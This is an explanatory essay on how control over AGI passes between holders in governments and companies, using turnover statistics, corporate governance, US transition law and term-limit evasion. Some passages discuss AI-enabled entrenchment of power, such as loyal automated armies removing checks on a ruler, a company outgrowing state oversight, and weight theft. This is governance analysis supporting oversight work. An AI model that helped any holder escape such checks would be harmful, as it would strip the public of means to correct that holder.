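# Leadership succession and the durability of control over AGI in states and firms

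## What it means for control of AGI to change hands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Control of AGI is the practical power to decide what developers train the system to do, who may use it and for what. Ordinarily, nobody keeps such power forever, because presidents lose elections, dictators die, and founders sell their companies or run out of money. Succession is the passing of control from one holder to the next, whether by rule, bargain or force.

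Political scientists have long studied succession in states, and economists have studied it in firms. AGI changes succession in two ways. A system that does the work of officials, soldiers and analysts may help its holder stay in charge long after people would otherwise have removed them. If control does pass to someone else, the successor takes over something much more powerful than an office or a business, possibly at a few hours' notice.

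### How near AGI is

Developers define AGI differently, so a system could qualify under one definition and not another. OpenAI defines it in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties it to risk, while Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels by performance and generality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) sets the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

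Some people think that AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The model's test results are mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up. On AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work, it scored 41.4 per cent, 吴 reports, and the organisation behind ARC-AGI does not call the model AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality arrived with the first large language models, though they were clumsy. Joscha Bach, who worked on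 AGI before the companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

Most of those who think AGI is still to come expect it soon. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. If they are roughly right, many of the first people to control AGI are already in their posts.

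The term "AGI" has lost some of its legal force. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on the arrival of AGI, but Brockman told journalists that this contractual trigger no longer exists. A declaration of AGI would therefore transfer nothing between the two companies.

### The layers of control

Control of an AI system is seldom a single thing in a single pair of hands. It has at least six layers:

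- legal ownership of the company or programme;
- the right to appoint and remove the directors or officials in charge;
- possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model (whoever has a copy and enough computers can run it);
- the computers on which the system trains and runs;
- day-to-day authority over training and use; and
- the staff who know how to do the work.

The first two layers are already separate at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), buyers of Class A shares receive an economic stake and one vote per share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T stock, which earns nothing but generally gives the Trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one Class F share,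 which also earns nothing but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. On these matters, they could outvote a buyer who held every Class A share. Employees vote only on a few specified matters, and the non-voting shares belong mainly to business partners.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the small print to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If that reading is right, a few resignations could shift control of Anthropic without any sale.

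A right to appoint also does little for a holder who doesn't use it. In October 2026, before the share sale, Anthropic's board had seven seats. The Trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so the deciding vote lay with Dario Amodei, who was chief executive and one of the shareholders' three directors.

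An AI company depends on outsiders for its computing. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers to lend it money towards the payments. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. Anyone who takes over such a company also takes on its commitments, and needs the goodwill of suppliers who may have views about the new management.

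People can copy weights, unlike the other layers. An outgoing president loses the office when the successor takes it, but when an engineer leaves with a copy of the weights, the company still has its own. Succession and theft can therefore both add a holder without removing one. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights too.

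Authority over training is the layer closest to full control. Somebody has to decide which instructions and values the system follows, and who settles cases that the written rules leave open. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the obvious arrangement, in which the project's governing board has the final say, including on changes to the rules. By default, the project would then have ultimate control over its present systems and the later ones it builds.

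Tarn, an invented company that has built an AGI, shows how a successor can gain some layers of control and not others. Its founder dies, and his sister inherits his 60 per cent of the voting shares. Once the estate clears, she has the first two layers, because she owns most of the company and can replace its board. But the weights are in a cloud provider's data centres, and the provider's contract allows it to cut Tarn off if control of the company changes. The defence ministry has a second copy from an earlier project and continues to use it. Tarn's head of research decides what goes into the next training run, and the sister, who cannot read the code, has to rely on his account of what it does. She could dismiss him, but forty of his colleagues have offers from a rival and would probably leave with him. She can stop Tarn from selling the AGI, but she may be able to do little else with her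 legal control.

### Entrenchment and capricious control

Succession can go wrong in two ways, entrenchment and capricious control. A holder is entrenched when no ordinary process can remove them. Entrenchment is weaker than lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers persists for a very long time because nothing can dislodge it, whereas an entrenched ruler eventually dies. Control is capricious when it changes hands or purpose suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how well the holder used it. The purpose can change under the same holder, as when an owner short of cash drops a medical programme overnight to sell surveillance tools.

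Control can be entrenched or capricious whether its holder is good or bad. An entrenched holder may govern wisely for thirty years, and a coup may install somebody better. Entrenchment is a problem because nobody can correct a holder who turns out badly. Under caprice, good conduct doesn't protect holders from losing control, so they have little reason to plan for the long term or keep promises, and outsiders have little reason to believe them.

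Measures to prevent entrenched power often reduce stability. Madison (1788) described this difficulty in *Federalist 37*, when defending the draft constitution of the United States. Liberty seemed to require short terms of office, which keep those in power dependent on the people. Stability required the same people to hold power for some time, since frequent elections would bring "a frequent change of measures, from a frequent change of men".

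Suppose that every holder, good or bad, faces a 2 per cent chance of removal each year. After four years, 92 per cent of the bad holders are still in place. If a reformer raises the chance to 30 per cent for everyone, only 24 per cent of bad holders last four years, but 76 per cent of good holders are also removed in that time. The reform reduces entrenchment but increases caprice. Suppose instead that good holders face a 5 per cent chance each year and bad ones 40 per cent. Then 81 per cent of the good and only 13 per cent of the bad remain after four years. Removing bad holders while keeping good ones requires a gap between the two chances, which raising or lowering both together cannot produce.

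A gap of that size is hard to achieve because it requires people who can see how the holder uses the system, broadly agree on what counts as misuse, and have the means to act on it. Companies and defence ministries keep much of their use of AI secret, which weakens at least the first condition.

The trade-off also appears in proposals for AGI itself. Forethought considers a project run by a coalition of democracies and recommends fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. Otherwise a country could seize power by multiplying its population, which may become easy if digital people count as citizens. But the fixed shares could, as Forethought concedes, come to differ greatly from the countries' actual populations, and the founding members would then be entrenched with more influence than their size justified. Forethought also favours an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding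 agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once had. A date known in advance allows change without making it sudden, provided that the holder still honours the agreement when the date arrives.

A rule can also do badly on both counts. In a dictatorship without an agreed heir, no ordinary process removes the ruler, and if the ruler has a stroke, power goes to whoever seizes it first. Even a rule designed to prevent entrenchment can have this defect. Hamilton, in *The Federalist*, opposed a ban on re-electing presidents partly because he thought it would force out presidents who had governed well and tempt ambitious ones to break the rules to stay in power. Whether he was right is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the strength of a country's courts.

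### Four questions for every route

Elections, coups, takeovers and bankruptcies have little in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them.

1. What triggers the change? A holder who controls the trigger, as a founder does who leaves only by resigning, can put it off indefinitely. A trigger that nobody controls, such as a death or a collapse in the share price, may come at any moment and regardless of merit.
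2. Who chooses the successor? Voters may judge how the last holder used the system. Creditors in a bankruptcy want their money back and have no particular reason to.
3. What passes across? The answer is a list of layers, and the gaps in the list matter as much as the entries, as Tarn's new owner discovered.
4. Who can stop or reverse the change, and how quickly? A court that takes four months to rule can give a chief executive the job back. It cannot recall copies of the weights, or undo what the system did in the meantime.

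A recent, undramatic change at Google DeepMind illustrates these questions. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for the laboratory. Hassabis became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Management decided on the change, the appointment came through Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the same management could undo it. Only day-to-day authority moved, while Alphabet kept ownership of the laboratory, the weights and the computers. A military coup would differ in what triggered the change, how the successor was chosen, whether the change could be undone, and what moved.

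### Why states and firms start from different positions

A state commands force and makes the law, whereas a firm is subject to a state's law. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The founders' 50.1 per cent matters because Delaware's courts would enforce it. If a chief executive loses the decisive vote and refuses to leave, a judge can order them to go and the police can enforce the order.

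A president who refuses to leave faces no such outside authority. Whether the president stays in power depends on whether soldiers, officials and judges keep obeying. MacAskill observes that even dictators have so far needed a coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow them, and that automated armies and bureaucracies totally loyal to one person would remove this check.

Forethought judges a private company less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government. The government of the company's home country starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can intervene by force, although how far the law allows this is a separate question. This power limits how entrenched the head of a company can become. It also exposes the company to a second source of arbitrary decisions, since a new administration may reverse its predecessor's policy towards the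 company after an election fought over other issues.

A government can limit a company's control of AGI only if it reacts in time. In what Forethought calls an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly produces still more capable AI, and a company might outgrow its government before officials understood what was happening. The company's internal rules would then be the only remaining check, and nobody designed or tested corporate governance to constrain political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders, or ignore both. For these reasons, Forethought prefers a government-led project that includes several governments, though it describes its conclusions as weakly held. A single government in charge of AGI would have no higher authority at home, so outside pressure would have to come from other countries, which could threaten war or refuse to supply the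 components for making chips.

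## How often leaders and organisations are replaced in states and firms

How much AGI could prolong its holder's time in power depends on how long leaders and organisations last without it. Historical records allow a fair estimate for political leaders, states and companies, but a much rougher one for chief executives.

### The turnover rate

The turnover rate, h, is the chance that a holder loses the position within a given year. A holder's chance of lasting one year is therefore 1 − h. If the rate stays the same, the chance of still being there after t years is

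(1 − h)^t

With h at 10 per cent, 90 of every 100 holders are still in place after one year, 81 after two and 35 after ten. Many researchers instead report a half-life, the time by which half of the holders have gone. A half-life of H years corresponds to a yearly rate of h = 1 − 2^(−1/H). With a half-life of two years, about 29 per cent of the remaining holders go each year.

The formula assumes that every holder faces the same risk in every year, which is rarely true. If 50 of 100 rulers face a 40 per cent chance of removal each year and the other 50 face a 5 per cent chance, 22 or 23 will fall in the first year. After ten years about 30 will be left, nearly all from the secure group, whereas a constant removal rate at the first-year level would leave about 8. From then on, only about 5 per cent of the remaining rulers will fall each year. The rate drops because the insecure rulers have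 gone, not because any individual ruler has become safer. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, describes this kind of selection among autocrats. Reformers tend either to democratise or to lose power fairly quickly, so few long-serving autocrats are reformers.

The formula also fails for fixed terms, but for a different reason. A president with a four-year term and a limit of two terms runs little risk of removal in most years, but faces an election after four years and must leave after eight. If the limit holds, the chance that the same president is still in office after ten unbroken years is zero, whatever the average rate of replacement. Presidents sometimes get round the limit. According to Freedom House (2026), the presidents of Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau cleared the way in 2025 to stay longer.

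A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so a ruler who serves for life is roughly eight times as likely to die within the year at 80 as at 60.

### How long political leaders last

Most research on leaders' tenure uses Archigos, a dataset that records who actually ruled each independent state, regardless of formal title. For example, it lists Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, when someone else was president. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) reports on leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. Their median tenure was 729 days, or about two years, and the mean was 4.2 years. The shortest-serving 5 per cent lasted less than three weeks, and the longest-serving 5 per cent lasted more than 16 years.

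A constant turnover rate cannot produce such a spread. If half of all leaders left office every two years, only 0.4 per cent would last 16 years, less than a tenth of the share that Goemans and colleagues found. The gap is wider for longer tenures. In sub-Saharan Africa alone, fourteen heads of state have held office for more than thirty years since 1960, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Africa's 'Leaders for Life'*. At the same turnover rate, about 29 per cent a year, roughly one leader in 33,000 would last that long. Producing fourteen would take some 460,000 leaders, but Archigos lists little more than 3,000 spells in office worldwide.

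A later count, Baturo's *Cursus Honorum* (2016), gives a somewhat longer mean tenure of 5.5 years for 1,501 leaders who held office between 1960 and 2010. The longest tenure was almost 52 years. About 11 per cent of the leaders were still in office when the count ended, so the group's full tenures were longer on average. *Archigos* now extends to the end of 2015. A series from the QoG Institute, *Number of years the leader in office continuously*, reaches 2023 but is imprecise for leaders who took power before 1966.

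How long leaders stay in power depends a good deal on the type of regime. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), a post on the political science blog Abandoned Footnotes, combined Archigos with Polity, a dataset on how countries choose and constrain their rulers. Absolute monarchs had a half-life in power of about 12 years, and the post cites similar estimates for the emperors of China (10 years) and Rome (11). Leaders who came to power through competitive elections had a half-life of about two years. Where a small elite chooses the ruler, as in communist one-party states, the post's figures imply a half-life of a little under three years. The post advises treating these curves with caution, but the order of the groups is probably right. "Autocrat" is evidently too broad a category for predicting tenure, since rulers whom a small elite can replace have tenures closer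 to those of elected leaders than to those of absolute monarchs.

Democratic and autocratic leaders also leave in different ways. Baturo classifies leaders by how democratic their country was in the year they took office. In democracies, 39 per cent of leaders resigned, 22 per cent reached a term limit and 22 per cent lost an election. In dictatorships, coups removed 28 per cent of leaders and 9 per cent died in office, but a quarter resigned peacefully.

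Some rulers have a strong reason to cling to power because losing it would put them in danger. Goemans and colleagues found that of the leaders whom domestic opponents removed by irregular means, only about 20 per cent escaped exile, prison and death in the following year. A ruler who expects one of these fates has much more to gain from using AGI to stay in office than a prime minister who can expect to join company boards.

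Leaders also lose office for reasons that have little to do with merit. Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, studied 160 countries between 1963 and 2001. Because growth and political stability influence each other, he isolated growth that came from outside a leader's control: world prices for the country's commodity exports, incomes in the countries that buy them, rainfall and temperature. This growth helped leaders stay in office in both democracies and autocracies, and it reduced coups as well as ordinary exits. Some leaders therefore lose power because of a drought or a slump abroad, even under well-run elections.

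### Regimes and states outlast their rulers

A change of leader often leaves the same group in charge. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, distinguish the fall of a dictator from the fall of a regime, meaning the leadership group and its basic rules. About 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. In Tunisia in 2011, by contrast, parts of the elite helped move the country towards democracy after Ben Ali fled.

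Regimes last longer than leaders, but by less than one might expect. Abandoned Footnotes measured how long countries kept the same method of choosing their rulers. The half-life was about 17 years for periods of competitive elections and nearly 32 years for full hereditary monarchies. Regimes in which a small elite chooses the ruler broke down about as often as democracies at first, but more often later.

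Dictatorships may have become more durable since 2000. Democracy Digest cites an estimate by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. They attribute this partly to digital surveillance and control. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other things also changed around 2000, and regimes will tend to look longer-lived in a period that begins with many old ones already in place.

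States themselves now seldom disappear. Half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist (Fazal, *State Death*). That averages about 0.35 per cent of states a year over two centuries, but the rate was not constant. An earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), found that conquest and occupation almost never ended states after 1945. States caught between two rivals were the most vulnerable, and a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. The post-1945 finding covers only violent deaths, so it leaves out peaceful break-ups such as the Soviet Union's in 1991.

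Older states may also be more fragile than young ones. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues used statistical methods for studying human lifespans to analyse premodern states. In their main database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, the risk that a state would end rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate. They checked this result against a second database of 291 states. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age.

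Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) explains that a state's "ending" can mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government and writing. Scheffer told Resource in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that he deliberately left out modern states, partly because they work differently. Even if the pattern applied to modern states, a risk that rises slowly over two centuries would make little difference over the first decade of AGI.

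*Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found U-shaped failure rates in some countries, where systems were more likely to fail when new or old than in between. An average failure rate over the whole life of such a system would understate the risk at both ends.

### How long companies last

A constant rate fits companies surprisingly well. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies that were publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. They count a company as born when it first reports sales in the Compustat financial database, and as dead when it stops. Apart from a few safer years at the start, the risk of death hardly depended on age, so a company that has been listed for thirty years is about as likely to die in the next year as one that has been listed for ten.

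Daepp and colleagues work in continuous time, where the share of companies still alive after t years is e^(−λt). The hazard rate λ plays the part of h, and for small values the two are nearly equal. They estimated it in several ways:

- Counting only companies that were born and died within the period gave a half-life of 7 years. This is too short, because it leaves out all the companies that were still alive at the end.
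- Dividing the number of deaths by the total years that all the companies lived, survivors included, gave λ = 0.058, which is a turnover rate of 5.6 per cent a year and a half-life of 12 years.
- Two methods that do not assume a constant rate gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years.

By one estimate, companies typically last about ten years, and a rounded 10 per cent of them disappear each year. That rate cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that not one of 100 million companies should reach the age of 200, yet several in Japan and Europe have. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, survived until its liquidation in 2006.

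Most of these companies disappeared for reasons other than failure. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of the disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent of the companies left the stock exchange, and 28 per cent disappeared for "other" reasons, which may include some failures. Of 100 newly listed companies, about 48 disappear within ten years. If the shares above hold at every age, about 22 of those 48 disappear through merger or acquisition and about 4 through bankruptcy or liquidation.

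A merger can happen without any failure of the technology, and the weights, the computers and most of the staff usually carry on under a new owner. When a company with AGI disappears, control of the system is therefore much more likely to change hands than the system is to end.

The rate at which companies die may have risen over time. According to *Die Another Day* (2015), an analysis by the consultancy BCG's Henderson Institute, the lifespan of companies listed in the United States nearly halved over three decades. But a wave of young companies joining the market would also lower the average age at death, so this is weaker evidence than a rise in the yearly death rate would be.

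### Ten years with AGI: a worked example

Suppose several different holders gain control of AGI today, and the AGI does nothing to keep them in place. How likely is it that the same person will still be in charge after ten years, and how likely is it that the same organisation will be?

The rates for political leaders and regimes come from the half-lives in Abandoned Footnotes. The "organisation" here is the regime, since the state will almost certainly still exist. An elected leader with a half-life of two years has an annual turnover rate of 29 per cent, so the chance of lasting ten years is 0.71^10, or about 3 per cent. A regime with competitive elections and a half-life of 17 years has a 67 per cent chance of lasting that long.

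A chief executive can keep independent control only as long as the company survives as an independent firm. That control ends when a larger company buys the firm, even if the executive stays on to run it as a division. At the yearly company death rate of 5.6 per cent from Daepp and colleagues, a founder who never resigned, died or lost a boardroom fight would have at most a 56 per cent chance of still running an independent company after ten years. Personal departures reduce this chance further. The table assumes, for illustration, that they add a yearly risk of 10 per cent for a hired executive and 3 per cent for a founder.

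| Holder | Yearly turnover rate | Same person after ten years | Same organisation after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 29% | 3% | 67% |
| Autocrat chosen by a small elite | 22% | 8% | 67% |
| Absolute monarch | 6% | 56% | 80% |
| Hired chief executive | 15% (partly assumed) | 20% | 56% |
| Founder | 8% (partly assumed) | 41% | 56% |

In each case the organisation is at least as likely to last as the person leading it, and with an elected leader it is about twenty times as likely. Anyone negotiating with a democracy over AGI should therefore trust commitments that bind the office more than the leader's personal word. The odds of lasting are much closer for a founder and their company, because selling the company is one of the main ways founders lose control.

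The results for executives depend heavily on the assumptions. If hired executives faced a 20 per cent yearly risk of personal departure, their chance of lasting ten years would drop from 20 to 6 per cent. The political estimates assume constant rates, so they understate the number of leaders who last a very long time, as the African presidents show.

### How far typical rates apply to AGI

Few companies build advanced AI, and those that do are far from typical. Daepp and colleagues found that companies which were larger when they entered the data tended to live longer, and Anthropic was already enormous when it listed. Its co-founders' special voting share also makes an unwelcome merger difficult. But Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing, and few companies have ever owed suppliers that much. Google DeepMind's future depends on Alphabet's decisions as well as Alphabet's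 survival.

At least one change of control is more likely among several developers than at any one of them. If five companies each faced the ordinary 5.6 per cent yearly risk of disappearing, and those risks were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 25 per cent within a year and about 94 per cent within ten years. But a crash in AI shares would hit all of the companies at once, so years in which none disappear would be more common than this calculation implies, as would years in which several do.

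World averages are also a poor guide to the leaders of nuclear states, who are among the most likely to control a government's AGI. In Archigos, a small country's short-lived prime minister counts as much as the leader of a superpower. Nuclear states have also varied widely. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years, until his death. Margaret Thatcher lost the support of her cabinet in 1990, and George H. W. Bush lost an election after one term. A forecast for a particular country should start with that country's rules for removing a leader and how reliably they have been followed, before using any average.

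Frequent changes of leader don't necessarily change policy. Before the 1990s Mexico replaced its president every six years, but the Institutional Revolutionary Party always won. A dataset of leaders would record frequent successions, although one party kept control. Such a party could entrench its control of AGI even if no individual held that control for long.

Low turnover can delay political change rather than prevent it. Treisman looked at the 21 dictators since 1875 under whom average income rose above $6,000 a year (in 1990 international dollars). On Polity's 21-point scale of democracy, their countries slipped by an average of 0.7 points while they ruled, then rose by 8.1 in the decade after they left. The average rise for all non-democracies was 1.1. Spain barely liberalised under Francisco Franco, who ruled for 36 years, and was a full democracy within a few years of his death.

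*When Dictators Die* finds that such a breakthrough is unusual after a death in office, but Treisman's wider finding covers exits of every kind. Autocrats made most of their changes in their first year, and over time became less likely to amend the constitution, step up repression or start a military conflict. If the same holds for those who control AGI, its purpose is most likely to change in the year after a handover.

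## Elections and term limits: handing AGI to a new administration

In the United States, a new president takes control of the executive branch at noon on 20 January after the election, a date known years in advance. The next handover is due in January 2029. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are roughly right, it will be the first in which an outgoing president hands over AGI, or authority over the companies that have it.

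### From election day to the oath

A single step, taking the oath of office, transfers the power of the presidency, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which does research for Congress. Everything before it is preparation, and much of that follows the Presidential Transition Act of 1963. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes the main stages:

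1. Before the election, agencies prepare career officials to run them temporarily once the political appointees leave. The incumbent president and the main candidates agree in writing which staff, facilities and documents each candidate's team may see. Agencies must also write briefing materials by 1 November, as the Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential Transition Act Post Election Requirements* (2020) explains.
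2. After the election, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, gives the "apparent successful candidate" offices, money and staff. If two candidates have still not conceded after five days, both receive this help until the result is clear enough. The winner's review teams then visit the agencies, where career officials brief them.
3. As soon as possible after the election, the winner receives a classified summary of threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force. The winner should also submit names for the top security posts quickly, so that investigators can check them before the inauguration.
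4. On inauguration day the new president takes the oath. Most of the old appointees leave, and career officials fill the gaps until the Senate confirms their replacements.

The transition lasts about eleven weeks after the election, which is little time to understand an AGI programme. The classified summary might not mention one unless officials regard it as a threat, an operation or a pending decision on force. If it is left out, the president-elect would depend on an agency's staff to raise the subject with a review team. The Act also makes no explicit provision for a president who dies or resigns between elections. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he succeeded Franklin Roosevelt in this way in 1945.

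### What passes at noon, and what does not

The new president immediately commands the armed forces and directs the defence and intelligence agencies, along with any AI systems they run. The president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, change who has access to a secret programme, and dismiss the political appointees in charge of it.

The president's power to dismiss officials grew in 2026. Congress had long allowed presidents to remove the heads of some commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling probably also covers other commissions that issue binding regulations or bring cases in federal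 court. In a companion case, the Court did not allow Trump to fire a Federal Reserve director, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports. A new commission to regulate AI would probably resemble the Federal Trade Commission more than the Federal Reserve, so each incoming president could replace its members.

A new president does not gain control of every part of the programme at noon on Inauguration Day. Career staff know how the system works, and a president who wants to retrain it needs their help. If a contractor owns the weights and the data centres, the president takes over only the government's rights under the contract. Congress sets the programme's funding and can pass laws on its use. Courts can block an order that breaks those laws.

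These checks differ in speed. Suppose the Department of War runs an AGI under contract, and a new president, on their first afternoon in office, orders it to search tax records for political opponents. An engineer could refuse within minutes. The contractor might cut off access within hours, if its contract allows that and it dares to. A judge would probably need days or weeks to rule, once someone had found out about the order and sued. Congress could take months to cut the programme's funds.

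### The reversal of the 2023 order on AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required federal agencies to write guidance on AI, appoint AI officers and in some cases propose regulations. By the end of 2024, the administration reported that agencies had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term and less than fifteen months after it was signed (Wiley Rein, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025).

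The revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under Biden's order, so Trump signed another order three days later (Federal Register, 2025). The new order required officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. Where this took time, agencies had to offer whatever exemptions the rules allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how the government uses and buys AI. All of this was subject to existing law and available funding.

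Much of federal AI policy survived the change of administration. The budget office replaced its AI memos in April 2025, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that the new ones largely reaffirmed the earlier strategy of adopting AI quickly while keeping public trust. The government's standards institute continued with its framework for managing AI risks. But the requirement that leading AI developers report to the government lapsed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. The US AI Safety Institute still exists but has been renamed twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how its mission has changed.

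The new administration mainly kept the policies it also wanted, above all the use of AI in government. A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature, so an order binds a successor only as far as the successor agrees with it. Laws are harder both to pass and to repeal.

Biden's order is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a government AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the order and the budget office's guidance only partly covered defence and intelligence agencies. Biden issued a separate memorandum for them in October 2024. An AGI programme would probably belong to one of those agencies, where a new president could change the rules without the public noticing.

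### What the 2026 midterms changed

Elections to Congress leave the president in command of every federal AI programme. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 256 seats in the House of Representatives and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count. The new majorities can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). WilmerHale expects the Democrats to investigate how the Department of War uses AI and how its relationships with developers have affected its decisions.

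The Democrats can't issue subpoenas until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and subpoenas are hard to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). New laws face a bigger obstacle, Trump's veto. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Based on WilmerHale's figures, the Democrats would need the votes of 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

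Forecasts differ on whether Trump would veto an AI law. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Democrats' AI bills as facing steep odds because Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, though Democrats could attach some of them to routine legislation that must pass every year. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first months of 2027. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it, since the Republican defeat may discredit his advisers and AI companies are toning down their opposition.

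### Term limits and how presidents evade them

Voters may keep re-electing a popular president, or one who has tilted elections in their own favour. A term limit is meant to make such a president leave anyway. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined how well these limits hold. They studied nearly all countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, and found 234 occasions up to August 2018, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. For each country, they used news reports and scholarship to establish whether anyone tried to evade the limit, how, and what happened.

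Introducing a constitutional amendment counted as an attempt, and so did a less formal campaign if the president took concrete steps and it caused unrest. Joking about staying on did not count. By this definition there were 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. In six of the 60, a past or future president stood to benefit rather than the incumbent.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
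| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder and rule through them | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

The 60 attempts amount to about a quarter of the 234 term endings. Versteeg and colleagues put the rate at about a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their term, presumably because that excludes presidents who left early. Outside the strongest democracies, the rate was about half. No leader openly ignored the constitution. Leaders who had first won power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts.

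Leaders who reach a term limit often amend the constitution because this lets them stay in office legally. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let President Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum. President Paul Biya of Cameroon also got an amendment passed, but used force against riots in which dozens died. Other leaders hand the office to a placeholder. The best-known example is Dmitry Medvedev, who became president of Russia when Vladimir Putin reached the limit, while Putin continued to make the decisions. Most placeholder schemes fail, perhaps because the placeholder acquires all the powers of the office and may decide to use them.

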